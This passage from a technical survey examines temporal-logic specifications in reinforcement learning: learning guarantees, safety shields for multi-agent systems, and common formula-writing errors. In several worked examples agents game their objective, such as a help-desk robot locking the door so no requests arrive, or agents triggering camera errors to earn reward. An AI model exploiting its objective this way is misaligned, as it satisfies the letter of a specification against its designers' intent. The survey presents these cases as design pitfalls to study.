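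This is consistent with the proofs for Almanac and similar methods, which show that each environment has a suitable discount factor. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) contains another theorem of this kind. But the right value depends on probabilities the designer does not know, so in practice designers pick a high value and hope it is high enough.

Average rewards avoid some of these problems. If the agent receives 1 on every step after it has reached the goal, and its score is the long-run average, then a run that reaches the goal scores 1 however late it arrives. The expected score therefore equals the probability of reaching the goal. Alur and colleagues showed that this approach works for "eventually" and "always", but that for "again and again" no single machine that reads only the labels works in every environment. The average depends on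 how often an event recurs, while the formula requires only that it never stops recurring.

They left open whether a machine built for a particular environment's states and actions could do better. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) proves that it can, for every LTL formula and without knowledge of the transition probabilities. It also proves that an algorithm can learn any LTL objective in the limit, meaning that its policies approach the best possible satisfaction probability as training continues. A faithful objective therefore exists, but the proof gives no bound on how long learning takes.

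### A tiny change can reverse the best policy

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses two almost identical environments to explain why learning can take so long. In a version with buttons, a robot must eventually get through a gate. One button opens the gate and the other locks it permanently, but only one press in a million has any effect. The left button opens the gate in the first environment, and the right button opens it in the second.

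A robot that always presses the left button is certain to get through in the first environment and never gets through in the second, even though no transition probability differs between the two by more than one in a million. Alur and colleagues call a specification robust, in a sense unrelated to robustness scores, if the best policy for a slightly inaccurate model is still nearly the best in the real environment. LTL formulas about infinite runs are generally not robust by this definition.

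Discounted rewards are robust, but only because such cases barely affect the return. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1 for getting through, pressing the correct button is worth about 0.0001 and pressing the wrong one is worth 0. A policy can therefore come within about 0.0001 of the highest return and have no chance of satisfying the formula. Alur and colleagues prove that translations into discounted rewards cannot rule out such gaps, even if the translations add states to the environment, as long as each step in the new environment uses at most one step in the original. The gap matters because real training stops at a policy that is only approximately optimal.

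### How much experience is enough?

A finite-sample guarantee fixes a number of training steps, $N$, before training begins. After $N$ steps, the agent must, with probability at least $1-\delta$, have found a policy whose satisfaction probability is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Researchers call a learning method with this guarantee "probably approximately correct", or PAC. $N$ may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the agent does not know them.

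Suppose each button works with probability $p$ per press. The chance that $N$ presses have no effect is at least $(1-p)^N$. The robot then has no evidence about which button is which, so in at least one of the two environments it will choose badly at least half the time. To keep the chance of a bad choice below $\delta$ in both, it needs

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^N \leq \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N \geq \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

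For 95 per cent confidence, this gives:

| Chance that a button works | Presses needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 22 |
| 1 in 100 | 230 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.3 million |

Because $p$ can be arbitrarily small, no single $N$ is enough for every environment. Yang and colleagues prove that the same obstacle rules out finite-sample guarantees for every formula whose truth cannot be settled within a fixed number of steps, and that such guarantees exist for all other formulas, which they call finitary. "Reach the goal within 100 steps" is finitary, while "eventually reach the goal" and "never enter a burning cell" are not. Alur and colleagues independently proved the impossibility for "always" formulas, and their proof rules out any expression for $N$, however fast it grows.

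Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on the two-environment problem with values of $p$ from 0.1 down to 0.001. The number of steps needed to have a 90 per cent chance of finding a near-optimal policy rose steeply as $p$ fell. A designer who does not know $p$ cannot tell from the number of steps alone whether training has gone on long enough.

### What restores the guarantee

A deadline helps because events too rare to show up in training are then too rare to matter much. If the robot has only 50 presses and each button works one time in 1,000, even the correct button succeeds in under 5 per cent of runs, so with a tolerance of 0.05 either choice is acceptable. With 5,000 presses the correct button succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time, so training must last long enough for the robot to identify it.

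When a requirement has a deadline, a rescue one step too late counts as a failure, and "always" covers only the steps before the deadline. The designer of a patrol robot that should work indefinitely has to give up part of the requirement or supply information about the environment.

Knowing a minimum transition probability is useful. If the robot knows that every possible transition has at least a 1 per cent chance of happening on each attempt, 300 presses without effect leave less than a 5 per cent chance that it has missed a working button. Knowing which transitions are possible is more useful, even without their probabilities. In the gate problem, the robot would then know immediately which button opens the gate.

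*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) relies on a different quantity, the time a finite run needs to match the recurring behaviour of an endless one with high probability. Given this time, the number of samples the algorithm needs grows only polynomially with it and with the size of the environment. Yang and colleagues also describe a 2019 method with a weaker guarantee. It trains for a set time and then reports how far its policy might be from the best, but the reported distance can be 1, which is useless as a guarantee.

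Changing the discounting gives a weaker guarantee. Some methods, including Almanac, discount more heavily at accepting states than elsewhere, but how close to 1 the discount factors must be still depends on the unknown probabilities. Other researchers change the logic. In geometric LTL, which Littman and colleagues proposed in 2017, each temporal operator applies only up to a random deadline. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe a discounted version of LTL that gives more weight to events that happen sooner and translates directly into discounted rewards. With these logics, the designer specifies a somewhat different requirement, and any guarantee applies to that requirement rather than the original.

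### Several learners and hidden information

These results concern a single agent that observes the whole state. The impossibility results also apply to teams, because a single-agent task is a Markov game with one player. The positive results apply to teams only if a central learner observes the whole state and controls every agent, which makes the team equivalent to a single agent. The number of combinations the learner must learn about multiplies with each added agent.

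ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* that the usual convergence proofs no longer apply when agents learn separately, because each agent's environment changes as the others learn. Suppose the gate's button works only while a teammate holds a lever. If the teammate used to ignore the lever but has since learned to hold it, the robot's earlier presses are misleading evidence about how the button works now.

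Partial observation makes planning hard even with a complete model, and for some problems no algorithm can always find the best policy. Checking a finished joint policy is easier than proving that training will find a good one. Adalat and colleagues use new runs of a policy to compute confidence bounds on how often it succeeds. They don't need to know the transition probabilities to do this, but the bounds don't show how close the policy is to the best one.

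### Shields that block unsafe actions

A guarantee about the final policy also does not cover training, when agents try actions to see what happens. Large penalties do not solve this. When ElSayed-Aly and colleagues raised the penalty for collisions between two agents on four grid maps, independent learners still collided, and on two of the maps they stopped trying to reach their targets.

A shield is a monitor that prevents unsafe actions during both training and use. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a review in *Communications of the ACM*, describes two ways to connect a shield to a learner. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces any unsafe choice. When this happens, the learner should credit the reward to the replacement action.

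Software computes a shield from a safety formula, which forbids some event at every step, and a model of the environment:

1. It converts the formula into an automaton and combines this with the model to form a game between the agents and the environment.
2. It marks every state that violates the formula.
3. It also marks any state from which the environment can force a move into a marked state, whatever the agents do. It repeats this step until there are no more states to mark.
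4. In each remaining state, the shield allows only the actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

Because of the repetition in step 3, the shield also blocks moves that would make failure unavoidable later. Suppose a one-way track runs from a junction through two cells into a pit. Blocking only the final move would be too late, because a robot in the last cell has nowhere else to go. The software marks that cell, then the one before it, so the shield stops the robot from entering the track. The marking takes time proportional to the size of the game.

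### Dividing a shield among several agents

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues adapted shields to multi-agent learning. In one example, a blue robot is in the cell directly to the left of an orange robot. If blue stays and orange moves left, they collide. A central shield changes orange's move to "stay" and gives orange a small penalty so that it learns to avoid the move. The shield intervenes only when a joint action is unsafe, and it changes as few robots' actions as possible.

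The computation needed for a central shield grows exponentially with the number of agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute one for more than two agents on the four grid maps. Their alternative, factored shielding, divides the space among several shields. One shield covers cells 1 to 3 and another covers cells 4 to 6, and each monitors only the robots in its own area. Orange can move from cell 4 to cell 3 only if it is allowed both to leave one area and to enter the other. The shield for cells 1 to 3 blocks the move because blue is in the way, so orange stays in cell 4. The shield for cells 4 to 6 has to account for such blocked moves, so it keeps any other robot out of cell 4 until orange has left.

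They tested both kinds of shield with CQ-learning. The table shows the average number of steps agents took to reach their targets, and how often they collided without a shield. With either kind of shield, the agents had no collisions.

| Map | Fewest possible steps | No shield | Central shield | Factored shields | Collisions without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 0.4 |
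| Pentagon | 10 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 13.2 | 0.2 |
| MIT | 18 | 42.9 | 28.4 | 30.0 | 0.9 |
| SUNY | 10 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 0.3 |

The central shield made agents faster on three of the four maps. Agents with factored shields were slightly slower than those with the central shield on every map, partly because robots sometimes have to wait at a border. In two further tasks, teams of four trained for 20,000 episodes. Without shields, they collided 207 times in the first task and 14,419 times in the second, but they never collided with factored shields. The unshielded team earned more reward in the second task, however. In Hsu and colleagues' later comparison with HypRL, only shielded agents avoided collisions on every map.

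ElSayed-Aly and colleagues divided each space by hand, using what they knew about the problem. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describes later work that extends factored shields, and identifies assume-guarantee reasoning as another approach, in which each agent's safety proof relies on limits that the other agents are guaranteed to keep. This approach can be restrictive. In the wildfire task, shields could keep both agents in range without communication by confining them to cells a, b, d and e, which are at most two steps apart, but the agents would then never reach a fire or a victim.

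### What a shield needs and what it costs

Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, a shield needs a model of the environment. The model can be coarse because it only has to cover what matters for safety. To prevent collisions, it must include how robots move relative to one another, but not where their targets are. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that low-resolution satellite images could supply enough detail for a rescue team. But the guarantee holds only if the model is correct about what matters for safety. A shield that relies on a map of burning cells will not protect the medic if the fire spreads to a cell that the model treats as fireproof. Könighofer and colleagues add that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system identifies objects correctly.

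A realistic model can be very large even if it includes only safety-relevant features. The best methods handle billions of states, which may still be too few for some applications. When agents cannot observe everything, a shield has to forbid any action that might be unsafe given what they know, so it may block many harmless ones. A shield can also slow learning by keeping agents away from experience they would have learned from. Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that people often find a shield's decisions as hard to interpret as those of the learned policy.

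Absolute safety is sometimes impossible, as when a gust of wind could always blow a drone into a building. A probabilistic shield allows an action if the agent can still keep the risk of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps below a threshold after taking it. In a simulated delivery task, Könighofer and colleagues found that drones allowed a 3 or 5 per cent risk learned faster and earned more reward than drones with no shield. They also did better than drones allowed no risk, which had to fly the long way round a building.

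The total risk of a run can exceed the threshold. In another of the review's examples, a safe action is always available and a risky one has a 10 per cent chance of disaster. The designer wants the chance of disaster over four steps to be at most 10 per cent. The shield allows the risky action at every step, because the agent could always take the safe action from then on. An agent that takes the risky action all four times faces a total risk of $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34 per cent.

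Shields also cannot make agents finish a task. No single step violates a formula such as "eventually rescue both victims", so a shield has no violation to prevent. It can at most keep success possible, for example by stopping a drone from draining its battery before it reaches its destination. In the wildfire task, a central shield with an accurate model could keep the medic out of burning cells and the agents in range throughout training, but the agents could also meet both requirements by never leaving cell a.

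## Can a formula also miss what the designer meant?

A guarantee for a trained policy or a shield covers the formula the designer wrote. If the formula differs from the intent, better training makes the agents meet the wrong requirement more reliably. The designer may have misunderstood the logic, forgotten a requirement, tied the formula to the wrong facts or misjudged what the agents can do.

### How often people get formulas wrong

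*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) describes a talk on robot planning whose introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor an audience with some knowledge of LTL noticed. Greenman and colleagues then surveyed 158 students of applied logic and 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, in four rounds. The first round gathered likely misunderstandings. In the other three, people translated short formulas into English and short English sentences into formulas. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

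| Group | English into LTL | LTL into English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 47% | 24% |

The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always". A wildfire designer who writes *near* instead of $\mathsf{G}\,\mathit{near}$ requires the agents to be in range only at the first step. They start in the same cell, so every run passes, however far apart they move later. Students had the most trouble reading "until". About half of the 57, and nine of the 11 in the last round, confused it with a weaker operator that can be true even if the awaited event never happens.

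Specialists make such errors too. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues surveyed people at a research symposium on finite-trace logic. These respondents got 34 per cent of their formulas wrong, although some were short of time. Students on a course devoted to the logic got 21 to 25 per cent wrong, and students new to it got 63 to 66 per cent wrong.

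*Right or Wrong* (2024), a study of how novices write formal models, found that their temporal logic properties were often too permissive. This kind of error tends to be harder to notice in training than an overly strict formula, which makes the agents keep failing. When the formula is too permissive, the agents can satisfy it by doing something the designer did not want.

### Checking a finished formula

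Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether reviewers could catch such an error. The 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, each saw 30 positions in a grid version of capture the flag. Each position came with a set of signal temporal logic constraints on the blue team's plans. Participants had to say whether every plan that met the constraints would win, whether some permitted plan would lose, or whether no plan could meet the constraints.

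Participants were right 45 per cent of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants did fairly well on valid specifications but were usually wrong about the ones that permitted a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. To foresee reward hacking, a designer has to look instead for a bad plan that the formula allows.

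People familiar with formal methods were somewhat more accurate, but they were about equally confident when right and when wrong. Replacing the symbols with English text or a decision tree made no detectable difference. A later study, *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), reported an average accuracy of 65 per cent. Active learning, a standard teaching method, made no significant difference to people's performance, with or without feedback.

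These results weaken a common argument for temporal logic, that people can interpret formal specifications. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that made this claim, and none had tested it on anyone but its own authors.

### Formulas that are true for an empty reason

Even a designer who reads a formula correctly may overlook an easy way to make it true. The formula $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{request} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{answer})$ means that an answer eventually follows every request. An "if ... then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so the formula is also true of a run with no requests. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction.

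Suppose one robot runs a help desk, another delivers what people ask for, and the formula requires every request to be answered. If the desk stays open, the pair satisfies the formula in 95 per cent of runs. If the desk robot locks the door before anyone arrives, there are no requests, so the formula is true in every run. Agents that maximise the probability of satisfying the formula will therefore learn to lock the door. A designer who trained the delivery robot alone, with simulated requests, would not see the problem, because only the desk robot can prevent requests.

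Adding $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{request}$ does not fix this, since the robots could answer one request and then lock the door. The designer has to require that the desk stay open, which the original formula left implicit.

Finite traces can leave the empty way as the only way. Suppose a robot should leave after each inspection and inspect again two steps later:

$$\mathsf{G}(\mathit{inspect} \rightarrow \mathsf{X}(\neg\mathit{inspect} \wedge \mathsf{X}\,\mathit{inspect}))$$

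The formula requires every inspection to be followed by another two steps later, but a finite run has a last inspection, so the formula is true only if the robot never inspects anything. Greenman and colleagues asked people to describe the same formula with a red light in place of the inspection, and seven answers, including one from the symposium, missed that the light can never be red.

Software can catch this second fault before training by checking whether any trace satisfies both the formula and $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{inspect}$. *STLSat* (2026), which presents a method for checking whether STL formulas can be true, describes earlier work that reduced vacuity questions to such checks. The help-desk formula would pass this check because traces with answered requests exist. The designer has to count requests in the trained agents' runs to find out whether the robots rely on the empty case.

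### Requirements nobody wrote into the formula

All runs that satisfy a formula count equally, whether fast or slow. If speed matters, the designer has to add a deadline. Otherwise, whether the agents follow a fast or a slow plan depends on which one the learning algorithm finds first.

A requirement can also go missing while the formula still looks complete. Suppose a medic must give a victim exactly one dose of a drug. One attempt is

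$$\mathsf{F}(\mathit{dose} \wedge \mathsf{X}\,\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{dose})$$

This means that at some point the medic gives a dose and never gives another. It allows any number of earlier doses, so ten doses would satisfy it. The correct formula for an endless trace is $\neg\mathit{dose}\;\mathsf{U}\;(\mathit{dose} \wedge \mathsf{X}\,\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{dose})$. When Greenman and colleagues asked for a formula meaning that a light is on exactly once, 14 people made this mistake, some of them at the symposium.

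### When the labels do not match the world

A formula with the right logic can still miss what the designer meant if its atomic propositions are wrong. In the medic's rule, Hsu and colleagues treat the firefighter's arrival in a cell as putting out the fire there. An agent's state contains only its coordinates, so no proposition can express that the fire is out.

This does no harm if a fire goes out as soon as the firefighter arrives. Suppose instead the firefighter reaches f at step 3, and the fire goes out at step 5 and restarts at step 8. The table compares three versions of the rule, where $\mathit{out}_f$ means there is no fire in f at that step.

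| Rule for the medic | First enters at step 4, still burning | First enters at step 6, fire out | First enters at step 9, burning again |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\neg\mathit{med}_f\,\mathsf{U}\,\mathit{ff}_f$ | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| $\neg\mathit{med}_f\,\mathsf{U}\,\mathit{out}_f$ | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{med}_f \rightarrow \mathit{out}_f)$ | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |

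Only the last version protects the medic throughout, but it needs a sensor to detect the state of the fire at every step, and sensor readings are sometimes wrong.

An automaton or reward machine can turn a brief mistake into a lasting one. Under the middle rule, one report of "out" puts the automaton in its Safe state permanently. If a camera wrongly reports "out" on 1 per cent of the steps when the cell is burning, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report in 20 such steps is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18 per cent. The agents may also learn to cause these errors. If the camera reports "out" whenever the firefighter stands in front of it, standing there earns the same reward as putting the fire out.

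One remedy is to keep a probability for each state of the machine instead of trusting every label. Suppose the camera reports "out" 90 per cent of the time when the fire is out and 1 per cent of the time when it is burning. If the agents start with a 5 per cent probability that the fire is out, one "out" report raises it to about 83 per cent and a second to 99.8 per cent. The second figure assumes that errors are independent, but smoke that causes one false report will probably cause another a moment later.

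### When the designer is wrong about the agents

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, trace some misspecified objectives to the designer's beliefs about the agent. The designer expects certain outcomes, such as the agent visiting one state and never visiting another, and picks a reward that would produce them in the environment as the designer imagines it. They call the reward misspecified if some policy that is optimal in the real environment fails to meet one of those expectations.

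Mechergui and Sreedharan give an example in which an agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the designer has confused them, so the designer rewards the wrong switch and the agent ends up in the unsafe state. They use this case to prove that sometimes no reward both looks right to the designer and works in the real environment.

The proof depends on assigning rewards to state-action pairs. Because the agent cannot act in an end state, the designer can only reward pressing a switch. A reward for arriving at the safe state would work however the switches were wired, and so would the formula $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{safe} \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{unsafe}$. This supports specifying outcomes, which formulas make easy, but designers can also write their own plans into a formula. If the formula were $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{left\_switch}$,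 the confusion would cause the same harm as before.

People may also fail to mention a state because they wrongly think the agent can never reach it, as when nobody forbids a robot to jump onto a table. Writing the reward as a formula doesn't prevent this, since the policy that maximises it may use the ability the designer overlooked. Such surprises are more likely with a team, because two agents may be able to do things together that neither could do alone.

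Mechergui and Sreedharan propose asking the designer about specific states. Their program uses the written reward and a model of the designer's beliefs to work out which policies the designer must have expected. A state that all these policies visit may be a goal, and a state that none visits may be forbidden. The program then looks for a policy in the real environment that reaches every possible goal and avoids every possibly forbidden state. If it can't find one, it asks the designer about the states that rule out such a policy.

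On five kinds of grid task, with grids of up to 144 cells, the program needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average. A simplified version of an earlier method, which infers the intended reward without asking questions, usually violated at least one expectation. However, the tests involved only one agent, the program already had an exact model of the designer's beliefs, and a simulated designer answered every question correctly.

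### Refining and grading a formula

Some remedies change the formula or how a program scores it. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2026) presents AutoSpec, which adds detail to formulas too coarse to guide learning. It works with SpectRL, a specification language whose tasks can be drawn as a graph of smaller steps. AutoSpec explores the environment and uses four procedures to refine existing steps or add new ones. For example, it might turn "reach the goal" into "reach the doorway, then the goal".

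Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original, and in their experiments, agents could solve more complex control tasks after refinement. The guarantee covers only what the designer wrote. If the original formula permits ten doses of a drug, a refined version may too, because AutoSpec looks for steps that are easier to learn and has no information about the correct dose. Every refined version must also forbid whatever the original forbids, even if the designer wanted it.

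Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, keep the formula but replace true and false with a degree of satisfaction between 0 and 1. The rules for combining values resemble those for robustness, except that "not" subtracts the value from 1. As in HypRL, agents receive the current value at each step. In the experiments, these graded monitors did at least as well as true-or-false ones, and in some environments they did better than hand-written rewards.

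Grading can also reward partial success more than full success. Suppose "fire out" has the value 0.9 when nine-tenths of a fire is out, and a run lasts 100 steps. One team puts out nine-tenths of the fire in 10 steps, stops, and collects 0.9 on each of the remaining 90 steps, which totals 81. Another team prepares for 30 steps, puts the whole fire out, and collects 1 on each of the remaining 70, which totals 70. The team that leaves the fire burning gets the higher score. Designers must also choose how to grade each fact, as they choose distances for robustness, and how much weight to give each formula.

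Adalat and Belardinelli treat pure safety formulas more strictly. Once the agents violate one, the monitor gives a reward of zero or a fixed penalty for the rest of the run, so the agents cannot recover the lost reward by behaving well later.

### Translating English into formulas

Designers can avoid writing temporal logic by asking a language model to do it. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic through Large* (2026) counts the errors in the translations it judged unsuccessful. The most frequent were:

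| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| Part of the requirement missing from the formula | 32 |
| Badly formulated proposition | 29 |
| Formula may be true when the requirement is violated | 23 |
| Expected temporal operator missing | 18 |
| Proposition defined but never used | 12 |

Some formulas had several errors. Only two of the errors were in syntax, so a syntax checker would miss nearly all of them. Like people, the models also left out temporal operators and wrote formulas that were too permissive.

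A better model would not remove every problem, because the English may be ambiguous, and only the person who wrote it can settle which meaning is right. When Greenman and colleagues asked for a formula meaning that a blue light "will turn on", they wanted one that was also true if the light was already on. Some people reasonably wrote one that required the light to be off first.

Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, describe a method called PICK that leaves this decision to a person without requiring any knowledge of LTL:

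1. A language model proposes several formulas for an English sentence, and a program adds variants that contain common human errors.
2. For a pair of formulas, the program finds traces that satisfy one but not the other.
3. The person decides whether each trace fits the intended meaning, and the program discards formulas that disagree.
4. If no formula survives, the program reports a problem.

In the drug example, a trace with two doses would be useful because the faulty formula accepts it and the correct one rejects it. A medic who knows nothing about "until" can then choose between the formulas by judging the trace. In a user study, people with essentially no knowledge of LTL classified a median of 8 to 13 traces, depending on the sentence. The candidate formulas were answers from the earlier surveys, so the study tested how people choose between formulas, not how well a language model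 proposes them.

### Are faults in a formula easier to find?

Advocates of temporal logic can accept that people make these errors and still prefer formulas, because a designer can read a formula, test it on example traces and check it against a model before any agent trains. Any fault in a formula lies in a particular clause, whereas in a table of weights it may lie in how all the numbers combine.

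The evidence is weakest for reading and strongest for examples. The symposium group that got 34 per cent of written formulas wrong misjudged only 8 per cent of traces. The specialist students misjudged 2 to 3 per cent, and the novices 20 to 27 per cent. The questions were short and each showed only one trace, but the results suggest that many people who cannot write a formula reliably can still recognise behaviour that breaks it. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool that generates example signals for an STL formula. The researchers, who have backgrounds in logic, used it to revise their own formulas for dangerous traffic situations, though that is only one team's experience.

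A clearer advantage of formulas is that requirements can be checked against one another. In a figure in Hsu and colleagues, the medic's rule is never to pass any fire zone. If "fire zone" means cells c, f and i whether or not they are burning, the rule includes $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{med}_f$, which contradicts the requirement to rescue the victim at f. A satisfiability checker would detect this before training. In a reward, the same two requirements become +10 for the rescue and −100 for entering the cell. The contradiction goes undetected, and the agents learn to leave the victim there.

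Software can also help explain a failed run. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, compute which events at which steps are enough to make a formula true or false, and which minimal changes would reverse the result. If a wildfire run failed because the medic entered f too early, such an explanation would identify that step. Their experiments show that the method works on real event logs, but not that designers repair formulas faster than rewards.

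People also often write faulty rewards, as Booth and colleagues found in the Hungry Thirsty task. The tasks are too different to compare these errors directly with those in formulas, but hand-written rewards are not a safe alternative.

All of these checks are limited to the propositions used in the formula. A designer who tests the wildfire formula on traces of the agents' cells can confirm that the medic enters f only once the firefighter has arrived, but can't tell from those traces whether the cell is still on fire.
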